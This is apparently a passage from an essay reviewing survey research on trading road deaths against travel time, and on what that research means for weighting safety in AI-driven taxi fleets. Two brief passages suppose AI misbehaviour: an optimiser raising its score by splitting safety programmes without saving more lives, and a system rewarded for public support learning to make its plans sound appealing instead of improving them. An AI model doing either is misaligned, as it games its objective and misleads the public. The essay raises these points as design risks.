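The widest gap in the table, a factor of 2.9, is far too small to explain why the rate from the Dutch transport plans was about 230 times the rate from the European route survey. However, the Jakarta questions used the same levels of time and deaths in both roles. If people judge a number mainly by the other numbers on the page, using the same levels would bring the two rates closer together and hide part of a real difference between roles.

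*The consumer-citizen duality* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2018) identifies ten reasons for the gap, based on four experiments in which people chose between routes both as drivers and as citizens, then explained their choices. Five of the reasons concern how people perceive risk. As drivers, people thought that the risk to one person was trivial, that their own risk was below average and that they could control it. They also doubted that they could tell a safer road from a more dangerous one in real life, and they took fewer risks when choosing for others than for themselves.

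The other five reasons are about what governments ought to do. As citizens, people felt more bound by social norms that favour caution. They thought the government has a duty of care for road safety, and that drivers are largely responsible for their own travel times. Some wanted the government to build safer routes because drivers tend to pick faster ones. Others wanted safe roads so that drivers could take the fastest route without worrying.

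Whether the gap is an inconsistency depends on which of these reasons produced it. A driver who takes the faster road because they think their skill makes both roads equally safe has probably misjudged a risk, and a rate learned from such choices includes that mistake. But someone who believes that governments owe the public more caution than drivers owe themselves can consistently take the fast road and vote for a lower speed limit, because the two roles involve different questions. We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from each kind of reason. People also gave their reasons after answering in both roles, and they may have invented reasons when asked to explain the difference.

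A designer setting the speed of a whole fleet should ask people to answer as citizens, because the delay and the risk fall on many people who never chose the setting, including pedestrians. Asking people to answer as drivers suits a choice that affects little beyond the passenger's own trip. But people answering as citizens can sound responsible by voting for caution in a survey without having to accept the delay themselves, so the designer should also find out whether they would avoid the slower service.

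Driverless cars also remove some of the reasons for the gap. Passengers in a robotaxi can't rely on their own driving skill, a point Mouter and colleagues make about public transport. And if the fleet's operator picks the routes, a government doesn't need to compensate for drivers' taste for fast ones. A new survey about driverless fleets would therefore be a better guide than either set of answers from human drivers. It may need repeating in each country. Mouter and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the gap is smaller where people expect less of government, as in the United States, and larger in Scandinavia.

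### Deaths avoided or risks reduced

A safety programme that prevents 60 deaths a year in a country of 6 million lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Researchers have used both descriptions in surveys, with little consistency. *An investigation into procedure (in)variance in the valuation of mortality risk reductions* (Kjær and Nielsen, 2016) tested whether the choice of description matters. The study randomly split 600 Danes into three groups of 200 and asked each person ten questions. Every question offered two compulsory ten-year road-safety programmes, paid for by a yearly household tax of 100 to 5,000 kroner, or no programme.

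One group saw the number of deaths avoided each year (60, 120 or 180), another saw the reduction in risk (1, 2 or 3 in 100,000), and the third saw both. The table shows how many kroner a year people would pay for the smallest improvement, according to the fitted models.

| Respondents | Deaths avoided | Risk reduction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,233 | 569 | 887 |
| Less good with numbers | 1,264 | 421 | 1,047 |
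| Good with numbers | 1,183 | 773 | 735 |
| Worried about a crash | 1,679 | 636 | 1,587 |
| Less worried | 1,100 | 544 | 696 |

People valued the same improvement 2.2 times as highly when they read about deaths rather than risks. The two descriptions didn't match exactly, since 1 in 100,000 of Denmark's 5.5 million people is 55, but a 9% difference can't explain a doubling. Respondents who saw only risks could have converted them to deaths, because the introduction had told everyone that about 240 Danes died on the roads each year, or about 4 in 100,000.

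Kjær and Nielsen offer two explanations, which could both be right. Mentioning deaths may bring frightening images to mind and raise people's valuations, and small risks may confuse people and lower them. The subgroup results fit these explanations. People who rated their skill with numbers at 7 or less out of 10 tripled their valuation when the wording mentioned deaths instead of risks, while the others raised theirs by about half. The wording also made more difference to people who worried about crashes. Respondents rated their own skill and worry, so both measures are rough.

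The descriptions differ slightly in meaning, which might justify some difference in respondents' answers. Avoiding 60 deaths sounds certain, whereas lowering the risk leaves the number to chance, and people might reasonably pay more for certainty. But if traffic deaths are independent events, the number avoided would usually be between about 45 and 75, and it is hard to see why so little uncertainty would halve the programme's value.

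Kjær and Nielsen do not call either wording correct, and suggest that their results may justify showing both. Showing both gives respondents more information but doesn't make the question neutral. When shown both figures, people who were less good with numbers answered much like those who had seen only deaths, and the rest answered like those who had seen only risks. The overall value of 887 kroner is a mixture of the two, and a sample with more people who were good with numbers would probably have given a lower value.

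The Dutch commuters who judged the transport plans saw only numbers of deaths. In a country of about 17 million people, five deaths a year is a risk of roughly 3 in 10 million per person. If the plans had shown that risk instead, and the weight on deaths had fallen as it did in Denmark while the weight on time stayed the same, the rate would have dropped from 6.1 minutes per death to 2.8. It might have dropped further, because the risk is much smaller than any in the Danish survey.

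### Insensitivity to quantity

People often value a large safety gain only slightly more than a small one, which researchers call insensitivity to quantity, or to scope. One model sets the value of preventing n deaths at n to the power λ. If λ is 1, preventing five deaths is worth five times as much as preventing one. If λ is 0.5, it is worth only 2.2 times as much, and if λ is 0, preventing any number of deaths is worth the same.

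This may be partly because people react to the numerals they see. Kjær and Nielsen mention an experiment in which many people preferred a 7 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance, although the second is better. They also cite a tsunami survey in which people would pay less to reduce a risk when the researchers stated it per 10,000 people instead of per 100.

Kjær and Nielsen found that their respondents gave significant weight to the size of the risk reduction, and they take this as a sign of sensitivity to quantity. The result shows that people preferred larger reductions to smaller ones, but it doesn't establish the model's assumption that people value a reduction three times as large three times as much.

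Flügel, Elvik and colleagues (2015), in *Asymmetric preferences for road safety*, tested this assumption with the Norwegian route choices described earlier. They estimated λ from the answers instead of fixing it at 1, which improved the fit far more than any other change they made to the model. The estimates were well below 1. Standard economic theory allows for some decline in the value of each further improvement, but Flügel and colleagues suspect that surveys exaggerate this decline.

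If designers built such a curve into an AI system, its decisions would depend on how the plans were divided up. With λ at 0.5, five plans that each prevent one death would score 5 in total, while one plan that prevents all five would score 2.2. An optimiser could therefore raise its score by splitting a programme into parts, without preventing any more deaths. A constant weight per death avoids this, though it fits the answers less well. Few people would say on reflection that the fifth death matters less than the first, so designers have good reason to prefer the constant weight.

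The designer must still decide which constant to use. With λ at 0.5, a survey about single deaths would give a value per death more than twice as high as one about five deaths at a time. Researchers could ask about several quantities, show respondents what their answers imply for each, and let them revise those answers.

### More deaths or fewer

Flügel and colleagues also asked whether a rise in casualties weighs more than an equal fall. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of choice, predicts that it does, because it holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. The Norwegian survey suits the test because it offered routes with more or fewer deaths and serious injuries than each driver's starting number.

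Among 2,290 drivers, an extra casualty had a weight of 0.399 and an avoided casualty 0.350. This 14% difference is statistically clear but small, and it fell to 10% after allowing for insensitivity to quantity. Drivers chose the safer route 75% of the time, whatever the starting number was, and about 37% of drivers chose on safety alone.

The difference was 19% among the third of drivers who thought their starting number was correct and 10% among the rest, as one would expect if people compare a route with the safety they think they already have. Some drivers may still have leaned towards the starting number because it appeared in every question and was familiar.

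For the Dutch plans, a 14% difference would split the rate of 6.1 minutes per death into about 5.7 minutes for a death prevented and 6.5 for a death added, both well within the margin of error. The asymmetry in travel time may matter more, because Flügel and colleagues found that drivers also weighed lost time substantially more than time gained, though they found no such difference for money.

The two effects multiply when people trade lives against time. Suppose a lost minute weighs 50% more than a minute gained. Someone who would accept at most 5 minutes of delay to prevent a death would then demand at least 5 × 1.14 × 1.5 ≈ 8.6 minutes of saved time to accept an extra death. At 7 minutes per death, this person would oppose both lowering the speed limit and raising it again. The taboo penalty in the earlier model of the Dutch plans produces a similar gap.

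Flügel and colleagues suggest that governments could use separate values for policies that improve safety and policies that worsen it. Such a rule is at least possible for a road, which has a current speed limit and a current number of deaths to start from. A new taxi fleet has no obvious starting point. Going slower counts as a loss of time if its designers compare every setting with the speeds of human drivers, but going faster counts as a loss of lives if they compare it with a cautious test fleet. Their choice between the same two settings could depend on which comparison they used, so they would do better to trade lives against time at the same rate in both directions.

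### The reasons given for a policy

A survey can also change answers by changing the justification for a plan. Taboo trade-offs tend to provoke outrage, but *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept them once somebody describes them as routine or tragic.

A minister could present a plan that would cause five more deaths a year as a way to shorten journeys. A colleague could present the same plan as a painful choice that lets nurses reach their patients sooner. The numbers of deaths and minutes are the same, but the second description presents the plan as trading lives for other lives rather than for time.

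People sometimes have good reason to change their minds in response to such wording. If the plan does get nurses to patients sooner, the second description adds a relevant fact that the first left out. But people learn nothing about the plan's effects if the minister only adds that officials reached the decision after much anguish. A researcher could separate the effect of the facts from that of the tone by testing one version with the new facts and another with only the new tone.

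The Dutch questions avoided this problem by giving no justification, just four rows of numbers. That makes the answers easier to compare, but respondents had to come up with their own reasons why a plan would lead to deaths. An AI system that explains its plans to the public would need to justify them, and language models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. If its designers rewarded the system for public support, it could learn to describe its plans more appealingly instead of improving them.

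However, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude from their review of research that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. A survey could help people reframe by showing them both descriptions before asking for a decision. Answers that stayed the same under either description would be a firmer basis for weights than answers to only one.

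### Lives saved now or later

Plans can also differ in when they save lives. A lower speed limit prevents deaths at once, while a new road layout may take decades. Economists describe how much less people value a later benefit by a discount rate, r. A life saved t years from now then counts as

1 / (1 + r)^t

of a life saved today. If r is zero, the date makes no difference.

In *Discounting health and money*, Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) measured discount rates for 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region. Participants imagined having mild back pain for 20 years and chose between treatment in the first part of that period and treatment in the rest. The researchers moved the dividing line until they found the point at which each person liked both options equally. Someone who considers the first 8 years as good as the last 12 has a discount rate of about 4%. The researchers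 didn't need to know how bad the back pain was, because it was equally bad in both periods.

The median annual discount rate was 2.2% for health and 6.5% for money. Saving 100 lives today is worth as much as saving 172 in 25 years at the health rate, or 483 at the money rate. But these people were thinking about the health of their own backs and their own purchasing power, not about the lives of strangers, some of whom may not have been born. Inflation and economic growth are also reasons to discount money that apply less to health.

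The method of questioning also changes the discount rate. Attema and colleagues note that choices usually produce higher rates than direct questions do, citing findings by Shane Frederick and others. For example, people might choose between a programme that saves 100 lives this year and one that saves 200 in 25 years. Anyone who picks the first appears to have an annual discount rate above 2.8%. If asked directly how many lives saved in 25 years would be as good as 100 saved now, the same person might say 100, which implies a rate of zero.

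Those two answers can be consistent. The person may value all lives equally but doubt that a programme will still work in 25 years, or expect better medicine to save those people anyway. The choice then reflects an opinion about the future, but the model counts it as a lower value on future lives. A better survey would state that both outcomes are certain and ask respondents whether they believed it.

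Discounting often has no effect on the exchange rate between lives and delay. If the deaths prevented and the hours lost occur in the same year, both shrink by the same factor, provided the planner uses one discount rate for both. It matters when the dates differ. Suppose roadworks cost drivers 10 million hours this year and prevent 20 deaths in 25 years:

| Discount rate for lives | Deaths prevented, in today's terms | Hours of delay per death prevented |
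|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 500,000 |
| 2.2% | 11.6 | 861,000 |
| 6.5% | 4.1 | 2.4 million |

At the official US rate of about 628,000 hours per death, a planner would approve the roadworks without discounting and reject them at either of the other discount rates. An AI system that plans over decades therefore needs a discount rate for lives as well as an exchange rate between hours and lives. A survey like the Dutch one can't supply the discount rate, because every effect in it recurs each year.

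### A time limit and a third answer

Most of the surveys so far had no time limit. In November 2021, researchers tested the effect of one on 406 people, who each judged eight dilemmas about a driverless car. The car could stay in its lane and hit pedestrians, or swerve and put its passengers at risk. Some respondents had unlimited time and others had 15 seconds. Everyone could also answer that they had no preference, an option the Moral Machine website had not offered.

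Time pressure made people more likely to choose swerving. People in a trial run had taken 15.5 seconds on average, so the time limit was mild, and a tighter one might have had a larger effect. Whether people saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no significant difference. In an earlier virtual reality study, however, respondents tended to protect themselves when they saw the scene as pedestrians. The still pictures used here may not have been enough to put people in a role.

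Respondents chose to swerve in 62.5% of answers and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Support for swerving is 77% if the no-preference answers are excluded and 72% if they are split evenly between swerving and continuing. Nothing about the scenarios predicted when people would have no preference, so the survey gives no basis for choosing between the two figures.

Respondents to the dilemmas weigh lives only against other lives, so their answers don't show how a time limit would affect the rate at which people trade lives against delay. A hurried respondent might look only at the number of deaths, or might skip the arithmetic that turns 20 minutes a day into millions of hours. Human drivers have to react in an instant, but the designers of a taxi fleet set its speed months in advance, so they have no reason to rely on hurried answers. They could give respondents a calculator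 and a day to think.

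## Whether the weights agree with each other and last

People can give inconsistent answers even with a calculator and a day to think. For example, a commuter might accept ten minutes of delay to prevent a death when choosing between time and safety, but give a money value for each that implies accepting only seven minutes. The commuter might also support a plan on Monday and oppose it on Thursday without having learned anything new. Or they might gradually come to care more about safety, so that weights from an old survey no longer describe them. The Dutch survey of transport plans can't reveal any of these problems, because respondents answered each question once, on one occasion and in one format.

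### Trading time, safety and money in pairs

The official US rate of 628,000 hours per death is a ratio of two money values. It makes sense only if a dollar spent on safety means the same to people as a dollar spent on saving time, which economists call fungibility. In *Consistency and fungibility of monetary valuations in transport*, Orr, Hess and Sheldon (2012) tested for fungibility among 397 British rail travellers who had recently made a journey of about an hour to or from London.

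Each traveller answered three sets of five questions. In one set they traded travel time against the fare, in another safety against the fare, and in another safety against time, with no mention of money. Times and fares were within 20% of those on the traveller's own trip. Safety was described by the number of minor injuries a year on journeys to and from London, which ranged from 3,200 to 4,800. The questions did not cover deaths.

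The researchers fitted a logit model to each set. At a fare of £15, travellers would pay 11.07 pence to save a minute and £3.34 to prevent 1,000 injuries a year. Dividing £3.34 by 11.07 pence gives an implied value for preventing those injuries of about 30 minutes per trip. When travellers traded safety against time directly, the value was almost 43 minutes. The table compares each direct estimate with the value implied by the other two, with 95% ranges in brackets.

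| Trade-off | Direct | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pence per minute saved | 11.07 (9.70–12.45) | 7.81 (4.99–10.62) |
| Pounds per 1,000 injuries prevented | 3.34 (2.67–4.00) | 4.73 (3.20–6.27) |
| Minutes per 1,000 injuries prevented | 42.75 (29.92–55.57) | 30.15 (23.05–37.24) |

The inferred number of minutes is 29% below the direct one. An AI system that used all three direct rates could add 40 minutes to a trip to prevent 1,000 injuries, then accept 1,000 more injuries to cut the fare by £3.40, then raise the fare by £4.40 to save 40 minutes. Each step is worthwhile at the rate for that pair, but together they leave the trip as long and as dangerous as before and raise the fare by £1.

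The contradiction is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Allowing for the errors in all three direct estimates, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The result is stronger in a second test, which forces all the answers to fit one consistent set of weights. This lowers the log-likelihood from −3,304.0 to −3,308.8. Twice the difference is 9.6, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But this test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, so it overstates the evidence.

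Orr and colleagues explain the gap by mental accounting, the habit of treating money for one purpose as separate from money for another. People often pay to save time, and they pay for safety when they buy a cycle helmet or a smoke alarm, but they rarely trade time directly against safety. Because the choice is unfamiliar, they may see safety as so much more important that they overstate its value. The format of the task can also matter. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a 90% chance of $30 to a 30% chance of $100, but put a higher price on the second bet. Orr and colleagues say they can't be certain which explanation is right.

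They nevertheless advise planners not to infer one trade-off from the other two, because they assume a direct answer is more likely to be true. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that people overstate how much they value safety when they trade it against time. For a taxi fleet, the direct question still has the advantage of matching the company's decision, which is between a faster ride and a safer one, possibly at the same fare.

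A gap of this size could change the company's decision. If the official US rate were too low by the same proportion, the direct rate would be about 890,000 hours per death instead of 628,000, and the slower setting, at 870,000 hours, would be worth adopting. This is only an illustration, since minor injuries on British trains are poor evidence about deaths on American roads.

The travellers' answers aren't credible as absolute values either. According to the survey, people make about a million journeys to and from London on an average weekday, or roughly 250 million a year. At 42.75 minutes per journey for every 1,000 injuries, preventing one minor injury would be worth 178,000 hours of delay, more than the Chilean drivers on Route 5 would have accepted to prevent a death. Like the Dutch commuters, most travellers probably didn't work out the total delay, even though the survey included the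 number of journeys.

### Answers that change on repetition

The most detailed evidence on how people answer repeated questions comes from kidney allocation. Because it concerns patients rather than delay, it can show what kind of instability to look for in a transport survey, but not how much to expect.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that participants were less likely to recognise them.

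In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people almost always repeated their answers to three easy pairs. On three controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Two answers picked at random from the same person on the same controversial pair would differ more often, roughly one time in five, because either could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

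Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on their unusual answers. For one pair, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

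In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time. They changed their answers least often when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and more often when the features were more evenly divided.

The true figures may be higher. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2015) found that people who agreed to take a second survey had already been more consistent in the first, and warns that repeat studies may therefore overstate how consistent the population is. The 404 participants were those left from 1,410 after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions.

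People don't always give the same answer when a question is repeated, which limits how accurate any model can be. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. This inconsistency limits accuracy most on close questions, which also reveal the most about a person's exchange rate. Active-learning algorithms select these questions, so they may collect many of the answers that people are least likely to repeat.

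### Changes in the fitted weights

People can change their answers without changing their weights, so both teams also fitted a separate model to each session. Boerstler and colleagues compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed almost as often, at 73%.

Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to pin down a person's rule. To measure how much, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. The session models for each simulated person agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants. The researchers take this gap as evidence that real participants change how they decide. But the simulated people never made random errors, and such errors would push agreement below 89% even for a person whose weights stayed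 fixed.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change. In their data, agreement between a person's session models declined as the time between the sessions grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but statistically clear, and random errors of a constant size would not produce it. They call such shifts in a fitted model "model instability". They then divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability:

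| Answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

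The table shows that people differ in how they change, but not how common serious instability is, because splitting at the median always counts about half of the participants as unstable on each measure.

The researchers also trained neural networks on each person's answers. The best-known type of model they tried, a neural version of Bradley–Terry, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the group in the last row than for the group in the first. Noisier answers would explain part of this gap even if nobody's weights had changed. But for the last group, errors also increased with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of four tests, which suggests the models became outdated within two weeks.

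### Preferences that depend on what came before

A person's priorities can also change because circumstances have changed. Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked 33 online workers how to distribute a scarce cure during an imaginary epidemic. Each answered 20 questions comparing policies that gave the cure to groups such as caregivers, the elderly and essential workers in different orders. The model scored a situation as

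R = Σ wᵢ min(xᵢ, cᵢ),

where xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure and wᵢ is the group's weight. Beyond the threshold cᵢ, further cures for the group add nothing to the score.

On average, caregivers had the highest priority when few people had received the cure. As more people in every group recovered, the elderly and those who had followed public-health advice became more important. The sample was too small to establish statistical significance. The formula also makes this kind of result more likely, because a group's weight can only stay the same or drop to zero. Participants' written reasons matched the fitted preferences fairly well, which provides some independent support.

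These people's answers were consistent, since one rule can produce all of them. Something similar could happen with delay. A commuter might support a first cut in speed limits but oppose a fifth, because by then the drive home takes half an hour longer. A designer who saw only those two answers might conclude that the commuter had stopped caring about deaths. The questions would be better if they included the delay already imposed as an attribute, so that the model could learn how the weight on a minute depends on that delay.

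### Surveys repeated years apart

An AI system might use its weights for much longer than two weeks, as governments do with theirs. According to a UK government scoping study, the recommended British value for preventing a death is based on a very small survey from the 1990s.

The closest thing to a long-term test of safety preferences is *Are distributional preferences for safety stable?*, which compared the choices of 226 people in September 2018 with their choices in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents chose between policies for treating contaminated water in a two-zone city. The policies differed in how many lives they saved and how evenly they divided the benefit between the zones. Half of the respondents imagined living in one of the zones.

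The researchers call the preferences "remarkably stable", and none of the average weights changed significantly, but the data don't rule out sizeable changes. The weight on each life saved rose by about 17%, with a 95% range from roughly zero to a third. The weight on an equal division rose by the same proportion, so people may have answered more consistently while valuing lives and equality as before. The weight on saving lives in one's own zone fell by 23%, which could easily be due to chance.

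Two studies of vaccines also found a mixture of stability and change. In *Stability of stated preferences* (2023), people set priorities for vaccination before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The number of deaths that a vaccine would prevent became less important to them, although the changes were small for such an upheaval. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) repeated a survey about COVID-19 vaccines three times in nine countries. Overall consistency was high, but the weights on particular attributes varied, and the pattern differed between countries. An exchange rate depends on just two weights, so it could shift even if most of a model stayed the same.

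The value of travel time is harder to track. Börjesson, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time*, compared national surveys from the Netherlands and Sweden, taken 13 or 14 years apart. For people with the same income, the value of time mostly appeared to fall. The researchers doubt that it really did, because a smaller share of people agreed to take part in the later surveys, and busy people, who tend to value their time highly, were probably the most likely to refuse.

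One of the Swedish surveys avoided most of these problems by copying its predecessor. In 2007, researchers reused the 1994 questionnaire, deliberately keeping its mistakes, and surveyed drivers at the same places and in the same season. They found that the value of time had risen. *On the income elasticity of the value of travel time*, which analysed two identical experiments 13 years apart, found that the relationship between income and the value of time had not changed. A planner could therefore update the value as incomes grow without a new survey each time.

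The 99 commuters who judged the transport plans came from a commercial panel and may not be representative. A 2009 Dutch survey that recruited from a commercial internet panel produced implausibly low values of time. Börjesson and colleagues report that the panel consisted mostly of people with plenty of time to fill in surveys, so the survey team recruited a new sample in 2011. If the 99 commuters also had more time to spare than other commuters, their weight on travel time was too low, and the rate of 6.1 minutes per death is too high for Dutch commuters in general.

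None of these repeat surveys asked people to trade lives directly against time. The average weight on safety seems fairly steady over a year or two, but the value of time may rise with income, so the ratio between them could drift.

### How much instability matters

Defenders of preference models can point out that the logit model already includes random error, under which people will sometimes change their answers to close questions. If a person supports a plan with probability p each time, two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. If the errors are equally large on every question, they shrink all the weights by the same proportion and don't change the exchange rate.

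This reply is right about occasional slips, but it doesn't cover weights that contradict each other or change over time. The size of the errors may also depend on the type of trade-off. The rail travellers' choices were only half as sensitive to differences in the weighted sums when they traded safety against time as when they traded money against time.

A single survey also can't distinguish disagreement between people from random variation in each person's answers. In the Dutch survey, 29% of commuters supported the plan that lowered tax and travel time but caused more injuries and deaths. It may be that 29% would always support the plan and the rest never would, so nobody would change their answer on another day. Or every commuter could have been undecided, with a 29% chance of supporting it, so 41% would change their answer. The designer has to settle a dispute between people in the first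 case, but has hardly any firm views to represent in the second.

Another defence is that individual changes cancel out in a large sample. Suppose 99 people are evenly split on a plan and each has a one-in-five chance of switching sides before the next survey. Total support would typically move by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than half a point if there were 9,900 people. This is a good reason to trust a large survey's average more than any one person's weights, and the study of water policies supports it.

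But averaging works only if people switch independently of each other. News of a serious crash could shift thousands of people's answers the same way. Averaging is also unreliable for close decisions in a small survey. In one of the kidney questions that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, a lead that another session could easily have reversed. Averages also don't help a system meant to follow one person's wishes.

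When people's answers change, the later ones may be a better guide to what they value. People who have never thought about kidney allocation might begin by considering every feature and then learn which ones matter to them. But tired people also consider fewer features, and Keswani and colleagues can't tell from the choices whether people were learning or getting tired. Some training methods give more weight to recent answers. This helps if people have been learning, but if they have been getting tired, it gives more weight to their worst answers.

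### What designers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to repeat some questions. If the Dutch researchers had asked four of their 16 questions again a week later, they could have separated error from disagreement. Repetition also makes each answer more reliable. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three attempts will match it about 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't explain why people change their answers, so the survey should also show them their conflicting answers and ask for their reasons.

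When different kinds of question give conflicting rates, researchers can fit one model to all the answers. Orr and colleagues did this with separate scales for the three sets of questions and got 35.1 minutes per 1,000 injuries, which is between the inferred estimate of 30.15 and the direct estimate of 42.75. The 95% range was 27.9 to 42.3, about half as wide as the range for the direct estimate. That precision is misleading, because fitting a joint model means assuming that the answers don't conflict. The compromise also depends on how much information each set of answers contains, not on which kind of question best fits the decision. A designer who uses a joint estimate should report the separate ones beside it.

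Deliberation could resolve some contradictions. The rail travellers never learned that their answers implied two different rates. Researchers could have told them and asked which rate they would stand by. But discussion alone may not be enough. In *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, Beattie, Covey and colleagues gave people the chance to discuss safety issues and key concepts, but problems with their valuations remained. Deliberation also takes time, so busy people are harder to recruit, and their absence would lower the apparent value of time.

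If the conflict remains, a designer can give the system a range of rates and look for decisions that hold across it. Suppose the taxi company's range runs from 384,000 hours per death, as in the European route survey, to the 890,000 hours calculated above. The company can reject both the slowest setting, which adds 3.5 million hours for each further death prevented, and the detours that add 2 million hours per death prevented, because each adds more hours per death prevented than even the highest rate allows.

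The middle setting, at 870,000 hours, passes only near the top of the range. To decide on it, the company could compare the worst outcome of each choice. Adopting the middle setting would waste the equivalent of 486,000 hours a year if the true rate is 384,000, while keeping the faster setting would waste 20,000 if the true rate is 890,000. On this basis, the company should keep the faster setting.

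The result depends on where the range ends. If it ended at 2 million hours, keeping the faster setting could waste the equivalent of 1.13 million hours a year, and the middle setting would be the better choice. If it ended at the 89 million hours from the Dutch transport plans, few decisions would stay the same across the whole range. The designers have to judge which surveys are relevant, and they should do so before they see which setting the range supports.
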